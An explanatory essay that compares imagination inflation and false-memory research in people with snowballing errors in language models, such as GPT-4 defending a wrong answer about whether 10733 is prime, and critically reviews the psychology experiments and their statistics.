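# Imagination inflation in people and snowballing errors in language models

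## How people and language models keep track of what they produced themselves

Imagination inflation occurs when imagining an event makes a person more confident that it happened. Psychologists often study it with childhood events. For example, a participant rates it as unlikely that she put her hand through a window as a child. At a later session, an experimenter asks her to picture the accident in detail, and she then rates the event again. On average, such ratings go up, although nobody has told the participants anything new about their childhoods. Garry, Manning and Loftus named the effect in *Imagination inflation* (1996).

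Language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT, make an error that looks similar. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 10733 is a prime number, which it is. GPT-4 answered "No" and then justified this by claiming that the number factors into 3 × 3577, which equals 10731. When the researchers asked in a fresh session whether 10733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. Researchers use "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact, and Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination snowballing" for cases where an early false statement leads the model to further false statements that it would otherwise not make. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a related pattern in the newer Qwen3 models, where an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim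 more often than it follows a sound one.

The participant treats a scene from her own imagination as a sign of what happened to her, and the model continues its text as if its own "No" were correct. Experiments are needed to tell whether the two failures have anything else in common. It helps to know first how people work out where a memory came from, and what information a language model has when it reads its own earlier words.

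### Telling imagined events from real ones

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term reality monitoring for how people distinguish what they perceived or did from what they only imagined or thought. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) described it as one kind of source monitoring, which covers every judgement about where a memory or piece of information came from. A witness monitors sources when she judges whether she saw the knife in the defendant's hand or heard about it afterwards. Someone who wonders whether she took her medicine this morning or only thought about taking it is using reality monitoring.

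The framework assumes that memories carry no label of origin. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, that people infer the origin from what the memory contains. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) list the kinds of content that can serve as clues: details of place and time, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of "cognitive operations", such as reasoning about something or imagining it. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio.

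Memories of imagined events have, on average, less detail of sight, place and time than memories of perceived events, and more traces of the effort of producing them. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so any rule that sorts memories by vividness will classify some imagined events as real. Garrison and colleagues describe the judgement of whether a memory is real as a weighted combination of whatever features come to mind, or else as a comparison with earlier memories of known origin. People who require less sensory detail before they judge a memory real will mistake more imagined events for real ones.

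People are also more likely to mistake something they imagined for something they perceived when the two are similar. If they hear a speaker say some words and imagine others, they later claim more often to have heard the imagined words if they imagined them in the speaker's voice rather than their own. Effort makes such mistakes less likely, because the more mental work people put into producing a word or an image, the better they later recognise it as their own. But an image that came easily may leave few traces of effort in memory, and people who assume they would always remember making something up will attribute a memory without those traces to the outside world.

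Most of these judgements are quick. Slower ones bring in other knowledge, as when someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party but then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. Johnson and Mitchell note that people tend to make this effort when a mistake would matter, and that errors increase when time is short or attention is divided. They also stress that the same process produces both correct and incorrect judgements. On this view, imagination inflation is an occasional error to be expected from a system that works by inference, and it doesn't require a special defect of memory.

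Garrison and colleagues tested the process directly with 45 adults and 288 familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". In some trials participants saw or heard the whole pair, and in others they had to supply the second word themselves. They then said the pair aloud or silently. A few minutes later they saw or heard a first word and judged whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or not encountered it. Recognition, corrected for false alarms, was 89.8% for pairs they had completed themselves and 82.8% for pairs presented whole. But when participants got the source wrong, they were more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. Their source judgements were also less accurate after silent thinking than after speaking. Producing something oneself can therefore improve memory for it without preventing errors about its source. Because the study tested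 single words within minutes, we can infer little from the sizes of these effects about memory for events from decades ago, but imagination inflation requires the same tendency to mistake the imagined for the perceived.

### Two explanations of imagination inflation

*Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes psychologists' two standard explanations of the effect. The first is a failure of reality monitoring. The participant pictured the broken glass at the first session. At the second, she remembers some of what she pictured, mistakes it for a childhood memory, and raises her rating.

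The second explanation relies on familiarity. After the participant has imagined the accident once, it comes to mind more easily the next time she reads about it. Events that people really experienced also tend to come to mind easily, so she takes the ease as a sign that the accident happened. This can happen without her recalling any particular scene. She could even remember the imagining exercise and fail to connect it with the feeling of familiarity.

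Sharman and colleagues tried to block both routes, in an experiment that Dudek and Polczyk describe and build on. One group received a cue about source: they were told to imagine the events through their own eyes. People tend to recall old events as an onlooker would see them, so this should make the imagined scenes easier to tell from real childhood memories. Another group received a cue about familiarity. Before the second rating, they filled in a questionnaire about how plausible the same events were, which gave them another explanation for why the events felt familiar. A third group received both cues and a fourth received neither. Only the participants who received both cues resisted the inflation.

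The result fits the idea that either route can raise confidence when the other is blocked, but it provides little support for it. A cue may also fail because it is too weak, and it is hard to tell from the experiment whether that happened or a second route raised confidence.

### Believing that an event happened and remembering it

The ratings in these experiments measure belief, which is how sure a person is that an event occurred. Belief differs from recollection, which means re-experiencing the event, usually with images and other details. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, give the example of a first birthday party, which many people firmly believe took place but cannot recall. People can also have a "non-believed memory", a vivid recollection of an event that they no longer accept occurred. *Creating Non-Believed Memories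 for Recent Autobiographical Events* mentions people who had memories of severe childhood abuse and then encountered incontestable proof that the events could not have happened.

Such cases are exceptions to a proposal by Scoboria, Mazzoni, Kirsch and Relyea, which the same paper describes. They proposed that the judgements are nested, so that people believe in the events they remember and find the events they believe in plausible, but can find an event plausible without believing it happened, or believe it happened without remembering it. Scoboria and colleagues also found that sensory detail and the sense of reliving an event predicted ratings of recollection well but did little to predict ratings of belief, whereas plausibility predicted belief but did little to predict recollection.

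*Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* distinguishes several outcomes of imagining an event, from higher confidence that it occurred to a full episode of recall. According to the systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, participants in the typical study rate events on a scale of belief or confidence, so a higher rating is evidence only of higher confidence. False beliefs are also easier to produce than false recollections. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues note that a person who comes to believe that a suggested event happened may later construct a recollection of it from general knowledge of how such events go or from details of other episodes.

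Non-believed memories also show that people can sometimes discount what their own minds produce. The person still pictures the event but no longer counts the image as evidence that it happened.

### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. All the text that it reads when it predicts the next token is its context. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes the probability that this token comes next:

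$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, and the tokens after the bar are the context. The software around the model picks one token. It may always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the end of the context, and the model computes probabilities for the token after that. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before that token.

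Suppose a model is asked whether 10733 is prime and gives "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45 (the figures are invented). Greedy decoding picks "No", and every later probability is then conditional on a text containing that answer. In training text, explanations of why a number is not prime follow "No" far more often than explanations of why it is. The written "No" also looks the same as it would if its probability had been 0.99.

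Zhang and colleagues suggest that snowballing happens because training teaches models to produce continuations that are consistent with their context, and a false answer becomes part of the context as soon as the model has written it. Ordinary generation has no step for deleting earlier tokens, so a model can take back a statement only by writing more text, such as an apology and a corrected answer. The researchers saw GPT-4 do this in a limited number of cases.

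### Turns, roles and reasoning

In a chat, the context is a transcript. A marker at the start of each turn shows whether it belongs to the user or the model, and many systems add another role for the developer's instructions. The model learns in training to treat text under different markers differently. The transcript, including its markers, is still one sequence of tokens, and the model still predicts what comes next. When the user sends another message, the model conditions on the earlier turns again along with the new one. Unless the software also saves notes somewhere, the transcript is the model's only record of the conversation.

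Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is one trained to do this, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward (for example, for a correct final answer). Writing the steps first lets the model do more computation before it answers, which helps with questions like the one about 10733. But the steps are also part of the context, so a false step can influence later ones, just as a false "No" can. Some chat systems remove the chain of thought from earlier turns before the next turn begins, so the context then contains the model's old conclusion but not the steps that led to it.

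### A record of who spoke

The participant in the window experiment has to reconstruct where her image of the broken glass came from. A model reading a chat transcript sees each passage labeled with its speaker, which seems like a large advantage.

The marker only assigns a passage to a role. It doesn't indicate whether the passage is true or guarantee who wrote it. A developer or an experimenter with access to the transcript can write a sentence into the model's turn, and the model receives it in the same form as a sentence it generated. A user can also paste the model's words into the user's turn. To find out whether it really wrote a given passage, a model would have to infer this from clues in the text, such as whether it would be likely to produce that wording. That would be much closer to what people do with memories than relying on the marker is.

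Once the participant realises that the broken glass comes from a laboratory exercise, she has good reason to give it no weight as evidence about her childhood. Recognising an earlier answer as its own doesn't give a model the same reason to discard it. The answer may well be correct, and a model that threw out every statement in its own turn could never build on a sound calculation. After its wrong "No", GPT-4 needed to check the arithmetic, which it could do when asked the question separately. A model can therefore have an accurate record of who said what, and its errors can still snowball.

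This fits badly with the first explanation of imagination inflation, that the participant mistakes the source. The familiarity explanation leaves more room for a similarity between people and language models, because under it she may know that she imagined the accident and still become more confident that it happened.

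## Imagining childhood events: the Life Events Inventory experiments

In the early 1990s many psychologists worried that some therapists were leading patients to remember childhood abuse that had never happened. Some therapists had patients repeatedly imagine scenes that might have taken place. Dudek and Polczyk give the example of Sheri Storm, who after months of therapy remembered her father abusing her and later realised that he had not. In a case like hers, the effect of imagining is hard to separate from the effect of a therapist's suggestions. Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman set out to measure the effect of imagining alone.

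The researchers gave 38 college students the Life Events Inventory, a list of 40 events that might happen to a child, such as breaking a window with one's hand. The students rated how sure they were that each event had happened to them, from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). The researchers were interested in only eight events, which they had chosen because most people would give them low ratings.

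Two weeks later each student imagined four of the eight target events, and the other four served as controls. The imagined events varied between students, so an event that one student imagined could be a control for another. The University of Washington press release *Experiments show that simply imagining fictitious childhood events sometimes makes people believe* (1997) describes the window exercise, which took about a minute. Students pictured themselves playing indoors after school, hearing an odd noise outside, tripping on the way to the window, and putting a hand through the glass as they fell. Meanwhile the experimenter asked what had tripped them, what they felt, and what they did when they noticed the cut. The script didn't include the answers, so students had to invent them.

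The researchers then said they had misplaced the first questionnaires and asked the students to fill in the list again. This gave the students a reason for the repetition that was unrelated to imagining.

The main analysis covered target events that a student had first rated between 1 and 4, the "did not happen" half of the scale. Ratings rose for 34% of the imagined events and 25% of the control events, so many of the rises were not caused by imagining. Ratings rose to 8, the top of the scale, for only six of the 112 imagined events and two of the 119 control events.

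The gap also depends on leaving out events that students had already rated as likely. Garry and colleagues later reported figures for all the target events, whatever their first rating. Ratings had gone up for 42 of 152 imagined events, by an average of 3.0 points, and for 38 of 152 controls, by an average of 2.5. Looking at the low ratings separately makes sense, because the study was about what happens when people imagine something they think did not occur. Still, the original effect was modest and came from few people.

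### Would the ratings have risen anyway?

A quarter of the low ratings for the control events went up, even though nobody had imagined those events. One likely reason is regression to the mean. When chance helps make a measurement unusually low, the next measurement of the same thing tends to be higher.

Suppose that 100 students are unsure about an event. Their settled opinion would be a 4, but their ratings vary, so on any given day half of them mark 3 and half mark 5. An experimenter who studies only ratings of 1 to 4 keeps the 50 students who marked 3 the first time. When these students rate the event again, about 25 mark 3 and 25 mark 5. Half of their ratings have gone up, and their average has risen from 3 to 4, although nobody has changed their mind. Among the 50 who first marked 5, the average falls from 5 to 4. The average for all 100 students is 4 on both days.

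In 2001 Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued that imagination inflation was only regression toward the mean. They repeated the experiment, with some changes, on 43 college students and 32 older adults. Low ratings again tended to rise and high ratings tended to fall, whether or not participants had imagined the events. Among events with low first ratings, ratings rose for 39% of the imagined events and 25% of the controls. The average rise was 1.13 points for imagined events and 0.68 for controls, but the effect of imagining was not statistically significant.

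Garry and four colleagues replied that regression should raise the ratings of imagined and control events alike. If 200 students all marked 3 in the example above and half of them then imagined the event, regression alone would raise about 50 ratings in each half. If 60 ratings rose among the students who imagined the event and 50 among the rest, regression could not explain the extra 10, because it affects both halves equally. In the 1996 experiment, the 25% for control events already includes the effect of regression, so the effect of imagining is the nine percentage points between 25% and the 34% for imagined events.

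In a general discussion of regression to the mean, Kelly and Price (2005) note that it affects experimental and control groups alike, so a well-designed experiment avoids the problem. They also mention that regression could explain some of imagination inflation. It could explain some of the raw rise in ratings for imagined events, but not the difference between imagined and control events.

Pezdek and Eddy also argued that if imagining raises confidence, it should raise high ratings too, but it did not. Garry and colleagues answered that nobody knew how imagining affects confidence in events people already think happened. It might bring back more details and make people surer, or it might mix invented details with real ones and make them less sure.

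Pezdek and Eddy also expected more inflation in the older adults, because older people are worse at telling what they watched from what they imagined, but they found no such difference. Their prediction assumes that inflation comes from mistaking the source of a memory. If it comes from familiarity instead, there is no reason to expect a difference, because age has little effect on familiarity. Garry and colleagues added that one of the events, finding a $10 bill in a parking lot, may have seemed too far-fetched to the older participants for imagining it to have much effect. When those participants were children, around 1933, $10 was worth nearly $120 in 2000 money, and there were few cars.

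Garry and colleagues are right about the logic of the control group, but Pezdek and Eddy's one small dataset can't settle whether imagining had an effect. Garry and colleagues found a significant difference when they reanalysed the data, but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and compared averages for just four events.

### What later studies found

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews systematically reviewed the evidence in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*. They found 19 datasets, up to the end of 2015, in which adults rated how likely it was that childhood events had happened to them, before and after imagining some of those events. Seventeen included a valid test of whether imagining an event raised belief in it more than not imagining it. The difference was significant in 11 of these datasets but not in the other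 six.

Brewin and Andrews did not count the 1996 experiment among the 17. Garry and colleagues had calculated the share of students whose rating rose for each event, then compared these shares across the eight events. Ordinary significance tests assume that observations are independent, but the same students rated several events, and a student who rates one event higher the second time may well do the same for others. Brewin and Andrews therefore preferred tests on each participant's average rating. Garry and colleagues explained their method by comparing it to testing a hand cream for allergic reactions. If the cream makes only a few people's wrists swell, the average wrist size hardly changes, so it is more useful to count the swollen wrists.

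Six of the 17 results were not significant, but some studies will miss a small effect by chance when they test only a few dozen people. The direction was much more consistent, with ratings rising more for imagined events than for controls in the great majority of comparisons. The review also offers a check on regression to the mean. If regression were driving the results, belief in the control events should have risen as well. In the nine datasets that had a significant effect and reported the averages needed, it rose in only five and fell in four.

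The effect is usually small. In 13 of the 14 datasets with average ratings from before and after imagining, imagining added one point or less beyond the change in the controls, on a scale of seven or eight points. The exception was an experiment by Sharman and Barnier, in which ratings rose from about 2 to 5.5 for imagined events and from about 2 to 4 for controls. Sharman and Barnier had replaced most of the usual list with less distinctive events, such as giving someone a gift for no special reason. Most people have probably done that, and imagining it may simply have reminded them.

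In these experiments, the researchers don't know what happened to each participant as a child. If a student broke a window and forgot it, picturing the accident might bring back a true memory, and her higher rating would be a correction. Mazzoni and Memon tried to rule this out by having participants imagine a medical procedure that doctors had not used in the country where they lived, taking a skin sample from the little finger. Confidence rose after participants imagined the procedure, but by less than half a point. The statistics are hard to interpret, because the researchers analysed this event together with a plausible one, the extraction of a milk tooth, and because confidence fell among people who had not imagined the events. Forgotten experiences probably explain little of the inflation for specific and rare accidents like the broken window. Experiments on actions performed in the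 laboratory avoid the problem, because the researchers know what each participant did.

### What a higher rating means

In nearly all of these studies, the average rating was still in the lower half of the scale after participants imagined the event. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 still thinks she probably never broke the window, but she is a little less sure. Some researchers therefore say that imagining an event is better described as weakening the belief that it did not happen than as creating a belief that it did.

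An average rise of half a point could mean that everyone's rating rose slightly, or that most people's ratings stayed the same and a few rose a lot. The second is closer to what happened, since only a minority changed their ratings at all. But the studies rarely reported how many people moved from the lower half of the scale to the upper half, so it isn't possible to say how often imagining an unlikely event persuades someone that it probably happened.

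Higher confidence that an event happened also falls well short of remembering it. Brewin and Andrews call a memory full only when a person has the experience of recollecting the event, usually with images, and is confident that the recollection is accurate. They call it partial if the person has the images but has not shown that confidence. Only three of the imagination datasets included ratings of recollection. Imagining raised those ratings in two of them, but neither report gave the number of people who ended up with a clear and complete memory. The studies therefore do not show how often imagining an event, without further persuasion, produces a full false memory.

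The rates people often quote come from memory implantation, a different and stronger procedure. Researchers present false evidence that an event took place, such as a doctored photograph or an account attributed to the participant's family, and then interview the participant about it, often more than once. Brewin and Andrews calculated that, on average, 47% of participants in these studies had some experience of recollecting the false event, but only 15% had what would probably count as full memories. Earlier articles had put the success rate of implantation at almost 40%.

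Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. The strict definition of a full memory excludes people who describe vivid scenes but aren't sure they are real, and a lawyer or therapist might reasonably worry about those people too. But researchers usually decide from an interview whether someone has a memory, and people use the word "remember" loosely. In a study by Smeets and colleagues, about two-thirds of participants seemed to report memories of nonexistent footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. When the researchers asked more detailed questions, they found that 80% of those participants believed they had seen the footage but had no recollection of seeing it.

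The 47% and 15% figures don't apply to imagination inflation. The students in Garry's experiment heard no false testimony and saw no false photograph, and their beliefs usually changed only slightly.

### Can people discount what they imagined?

The students in these experiments imagined the events only a short time before the second rating, and presumably most could have said so if asked. If they had fully discounted what they imagined, their ratings of those events would have changed no more than their ratings of control events.

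Sharman, Garry and Hunt (2005), in *Using source cues and familiarity cues to resist imagination inflation*, tested whether two cues would help people resist the effect, an instruction to imagine events through their own eyes and a plausibility questionnaire. Only the participants who received both cues showed no inflation.

Both cues are indirect. Nobody told the participants that imagining an event might make it seem more real, or asked them to disregard the exercise when rating the events. The instruction about perspective only changed what they pictured. The experiment therefore shows that inflation depends on the conditions under which people imagine and judge, but not how well they could discount the imagining if asked.

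Other evidence suggests that perspective may matter even without a second cue. In two experiments included in Brewin and Andrews's review, Marsh and colleagues compared imagining an event through one's own eyes with imagining it as an onlooker would see it. Only the onlooker's view produced significant inflation in both experiments. This doesn't quite contradict Sharman's result, because an effect can exist without reaching significance, but it leaves open whether people need both cues.

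### Doubting one's own memory

Dudek and Polczyk tested the cues again in a larger study and also asked what happens when people lose trust in their memories. Such distrust may make false memories more likely, because someone who doubts her own memory may rely more on what others suggest. The researchers cite the case of Paul Ingram, who confessed to sexual abuse after interrogators had undermined his trust in his memory. He visualised scenes that detectives suggested and then supplied details of crimes that, according to Dudek and Polczyk, never happened.

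The researchers expected memory distrust to matter most in people who had received a cue. Someone who notices that the imagined broken glass doesn't fit with her real memories has to decide which to believe. She can dismiss the image if she trusts her memory, but she may accept it if she doesn't. Someone who never notices the mismatch doesn't have to make that decision.

The study was a registered report, so the researchers submitted their hypotheses and planned analyses for review before collecting the data. They analysed results from 279 people in Poland, mostly women and mostly in their early twenties. The participants first rated 20 childhood events online. About a week later they came to a laboratory, supposedly to practise a technique for controlling their dreams, and imagined three of six target events, chosen at random. The other three were controls. Half of the participants imagined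 the events through their own eyes and half as an onlooker.

After another week the researchers tried to make about half of the participants doubt their memories. This group had to recall eight events from before the age of 10, a difficult task that tends to make people think their memory is poor. They also spent two minutes memorising 60 words, then received false computer feedback that they had done badly compared with others. Finally they read vague statements about memory that fit almost anyone, such as that they might often have a word on the tip of their tongue. Everyone then rated the childhood events again, either before or after the plausibility questionnaire.

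Imagination inflation appeared clearly. Ratings rose by an average of 0.74 points for imagined events and 0.18 for control events, so imagining added about 0.56 points on the 8-point scale. Most earlier studies had found a similar effect, but this sample was much larger than the original study's 38 students.

The treatment meant to create distrust also worked. Average trust in memory, rated on a sliding scale, fell from 71 to 53 in the treated group and hardly changed in the other group. But the people who had lost trust in their memories did not show more inflation, and the cues did not change this. The predicted interaction between distrust, cues and imagining was far from significant (p = 0.44).

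Dudek and Polczyk also measured distrust as a lasting trait, with one questionnaire about forgetting and another about remembering things that never happened. Neither score was related to inflation, with correlations of -0.06 and 0.05. They calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data were about 7.6 times more probable if worry about forgetting was unrelated to inflation than if it was related, and about 6.5 times more probable in the case of worry about false memories. This is moderate evidence that the trait has no effect. Vivid imagery, a tendency to become absorbed in experiences, and dissociation made no significant difference either, although some earlier studies had linked imagery and dissociation to inflation.

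The results don't rule out an effect of distrust. Participants still trusted their memories a fair amount after the treatment, much more than someone in Ingram's position might have. The treatment also challenged their memory in general, without giving them a reason to doubt what they knew about the particular events they had imagined. And with about 300 participants, the researchers had planned to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one.

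On the cues, the study gives only weak support to Sharman and colleagues. The table shows the average rise in ratings for imagined events.

| | No cue | One cue | Both cues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the distrust treatment | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| With the distrust treatment | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

Both cues together made a significant difference among participants who had not received the distrust treatment (p = 0.012), but one cue alone did not, which matches the earlier experiment. The cues gave no protection to participants who had received the treatment. Dudek and Polczyk suggest that distrust may have blocked the cues' effect.

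That suggestion calls for caution because the comparison between no cue and both cues was the only one of the researchers' 12 comparisons between numbers of cues to reach significance. A single such result can easily occur by chance. This one is somewhat more credible because Sharman and colleagues had found the same pattern before, but the idea that distrust cancels the benefit has no such support, and the interaction tests designed to detect it were not significant.

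The table also leaves out the control events, and as the dispute over regression showed, the effect of imagining is the difference between the changes in imagined and control events. Without the distrust treatment, ratings rose less with both cues than with none, by 0.75 points for imagined events and 0.28 for controls, so only 0.47 points of the reduction can be specific to imagining. With the distrust treatment, both cues went with higher ratings for imagined events (by 0.46) and for controls (by 0.40), so that increase had little to do with imagining. The cues may have helped the people who still trusted their memories, but the study doesn't establish that they did.

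Dudek and Polczyk also could not check whether the cues worked as intended. To know whether a participant had noticed a mismatch between what she imagined and what she remembered, they would have needed to know what she remembered about the event and whether that memory was true. They recommend that future studies use simple actions that participants perform or imagine in the laboratory.

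## Imagining simple actions in the laboratory

*Imagination inflation for action events* (Goff and Roediger, 1998) describes two experiments that used small actions, such as breaking a toothpick. The experimenters controlled which actions each participant performed, so they knew which later claims were false. A rise in false claims couldn't come from participants recalling real events they had forgotten.

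At the first session, participants heard short statements such as "Break the toothpick". They only listened to some statements, and for others they also performed the action or imagined performing it. At the second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing various actions one, three or five times each. Some of these actions came from the first session and others were new. The third session tested their memory of the first session only. Participants had to pick out the statements they had heard in that session and say whether they had performed the action, imagined it or only heard the statement.

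The more often participants had imagined an action at the second session, the more often they falsely claimed to have performed it at the first. This happened with actions they had only heard about at the first session and with actions that had not come up there. A participant who falsely claims to have performed an action that had not come up at the first session both assigns it to the wrong session and mistakes imagining it for doing it.

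The answers also differ from ratings on the Life Events Inventory because a participant who answers "performed" makes a definite claim about her own past. But since she chooses from a short list, her answer doesn't show whether she remembers the toothpick snapping or is picking the option that seems most likely.

### How often people claim to have done it

In *Effective Cue Utilization Reduces Memory Errors in Older Adults* (2006), Thomas and Bulevich used nearly the same procedure with 54 younger adults (average age 23) and 54 older adults (average age 75). Their 45 actions were deliberately odd, such as kissing a toy frog or putting staples in a picture frame. People are unlikely to do these things at home between sessions, whereas they sometimes break a toothpick, which could confuse their memory of what they did in the laboratory.

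At the first session, each participant performed 15 of the actions and imagined another 15, spending 15 seconds on each. The remaining 15 did not come up. A day later, participants imagined some actions from each group, either once or five times, with the objects in front of them. The experimenter prompted them for sensory detail, such as the frog's colour and how it felt against their lips. Half of the participants took the test two days later and the other half two weeks later. The table gives the percentage of actions they said they had performed at the first session.

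| What happened at the first session | Times imagined later | Younger, 2 days | Younger, 2 weeks | Older, 2 days | Older, 2 weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Action did not come up | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| | 5 | 1 | 20 | 17 | 41 |
| Participant imagined it | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| | 1 | 2 | 11 | 16 | 39 |
| | 5 | 1 | 23 | 27 | 46 |
| Participant performed it | 0 | 94 | 68 | 92 | 48 |
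| | 1 | 98 | 87 | 96 | 76 |
| | 5 | 97 | 89 | 98 | 89 |

After two weeks, younger adults claimed to have performed one in five of the actions that were not part of the first session but that they had later imagined five times. Older adults claimed about two in five. When they had not imagined the new actions, both groups claimed to have performed only 3% or 4% of them, so guessing alone produced few false claims.

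The delay made a large difference. Younger adults tested after two days made almost no false claims, however often they had imagined an action. Thomas and Bulevich think the participants could still use details from the first session to tell what they had really done. They acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether a shorter delay leaves more details in memory or makes people better at using the details they have. Another, simpler explanation could be that people find it harder to tell two sessions apart when both are about two weeks old. The first and second sessions were three and two days old at the early test, but 15 and 14 days old at the late test.

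Imagining an action also made people more likely to say, correctly, that they had performed it. Among younger adults tested after two weeks, this rate rose from 68% with no later imagining to 89% with five imaginings. But the rate for actions that had never come up rose by almost as much, from 3% to 20%. Among older adults, the two increases were 41 and 37 percentage points. Imagining an action seems to have made people readier to say they had performed it, whether or not they had. Their ability to recognise which actions belonged to the first session declined as the number of imaginings went up.

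Older adults made more errors than younger ones, an age difference that Pezdek and Eddy had not found with childhood events. The difference fits the explanation that people mistake the source of what they remember, but familiarity might also explain it, because people who remember few details may rely more on a feeling of familiarity.

These percentages don't show that imagination affects memory more in the laboratory, although they look much more dramatic than the half-point rises in studies of childhood. Putting staples in a picture frame had no consequences for a participant, and she had to keep track of 45 such actions across two similar sessions. People have better reasons to think they would remember an accident with a window, which would have been frightening and might have left a scar.

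### Odd actions, vivid images and a walk around campus

Thomas and Bulevich's results suggest that the oddness of an action gives people limited protection against falsely remembering that they did it. They cite earlier experiments by Thomas and Loftus, and by all three researchers together, in which false claims also rose with repeated imagining.

Seamon, Philbin and Harrison (2006), in *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, moved the procedure outdoors. One group of participants walked around a university campus and performed or imagined performing various actions. Another group watched the experimenter perform the actions or imagined the experimenter performing them. Some actions were ordinary and others were bizarre. Wesleyan University's *Soda Machine Betrothal or False Memory?* describes people down on one knee in front of the drinks machine. On a second walk a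 day later, participants encountered some of the same actions along with new ones. Two weeks after that, they were tested on their memory of the first walk.

Imagining an action once was enough to produce false recollections of it, for both ordinary and bizarre actions. It didn't matter whether participants had imagined themselves or the experimenter performing the action. Because the study took place on a campus rather than at a single laboratory table, it is also harder to blame the errors on every action having the same setting.

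The amount of sensory detail in what people imagine also seems to matter. Stróżak (2008), in *Mindfulness/mindlessness as a new factor influencing false memories*, lists it among the factors that increase false claims, along with the number of imaginings and the delay before the test. The evidence for sensory detail comes from the 2003 experiments by Thomas, Bulevich and Loftus. More detail should make an imagined action harder to tell from a performed one, but it also takes more effort to imagine, which should help people recognise the image as their own. The finding suggests that the added realism outweighs any help from the extra effort.

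Stróżak's own experiment found no imagination inflation. He gave 24 students actions from Goff and Roediger's list that needed no objects, such as crossing their fingers. Right after the first session, half of the students imagined 12 of the actions three times each. A week later, these students were no more likely than the others to claim that they had performed actions that had not been presented.

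This is weak evidence against the effect. Only 12 people imagined actions, and only three of the 12 actions they imagined were new to them. Stróżak also counted an answer only if the student's confidence was at least 5 on a 7-point scale, so he would have missed hesitant false claims. The result shows that the effect can be hard to detect in a small experiment with few imaginings.

On the day of the test, half of Stróżak's students were also falsely told that they tended to underestimate how often things had happened. On average, these students said they had imagined 4.4 actions that had not come up, compared with 2.3 among the other students, and had merely heard 4.9, compared with 2.2. But they didn't claim to have performed more of them. The feedback apparently lowered their standard for saying they had imagined or heard an action, but not for saying they had performed it.

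### Does it help to know about the problem?

In a second experiment, with 216 older adults and 108 students, Thomas and Bulevich warned participants before the test that they had repeatedly imagined some actions in the second session that had not come up in the first. They asked participants to take special care in telling the sessions apart.

Half of the participants also received advice on how to do this. They learned that memories of performing an action may include how an object felt in the hand, looked or smelled, or how they felt at the time. Memories of imagining it might include closing their eyes or hearing the experimenter read out the action. If an action was not part of the first session, any such details would have to come from the second.

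The advice helped older adults. Among those tested after two weeks, the ones who received only the warning claimed to have performed 46% of the new actions they had imagined five times. The figure was 31% for those who also received the advice. The advice also lowered the figure among older adults tested after two days. Older adults must therefore have kept some useful details in memory that they didn't consult unless told to.

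There is no sign that the warning alone did much. The 46% is slightly higher than the 41% in the first experiment, where participants were told to answer from their memory of the first session. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments tested different people and used different forms of the test. A warning might fail because, although everyone knew that some of their memories came from imagining, they couldn't give an imagined action less weight unless they recognised it as imagined.

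This experiment comes closer than the childhood studies to measuring people's ability to discount what they imagined, because the instructions addressed the error directly. Even with this advice, older adults made false claims about almost a third of the actions they had imagined five times.

### When imagining reduces false memories

Imagining can also protect people against false memories. In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott procedure, a common laboratory task, people study a list of related words such as "baker", "butter", "dough" and "flour". Many later remember the word "bread", which was not on the list. In *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021) review experiments in which people made fewer such errors if they formed a mental image of each word while studying it. Other experiments found no effect of imagery on false recall,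 and one found more false recall among people who generally have vivid mental images.

Maraver and colleagues tested whether imagery would also help with sentences that lead readers to infer something unstated. For example, people who read that a karate champion hit a cinder block often remember later that he broke it. Participants read 60 Portuguese sentences of this kind for 4.5 seconds each. After a break, they filled in the critical words missing from the same sentences. In the karate example, "hit" counted as correct, and "broke" or "destroyed" counted as a false memory.

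In the first experiment, 40 people imagined what each sentence described and then saw a blank screen for five seconds. Another 40 tried to memorise the sentences and 40 just paid attention to them, but both of these groups had to solve an arithmetic problem after each sentence. The people who imagined gave the correct word for 41% of the sentences and the inferred word for 36%. Those who tried to memorise gave the correct word for 20% and the inferred word for 49%.

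The comparison isn't fair to memorising, because the people who imagined also had time to rehearse. So in a second experiment, the researchers gave some people in each group the free time and had the others do arithmetic. With free time, those who imagined filled in the inferred word for 38% of the sentences, compared with 45% for those who memorised. With arithmetic, the figures were 44% and 48%. Imagining had a clearer effect on correct answers, raising them from 32% to 46% with free time and from 29% to 34% with arithmetic.

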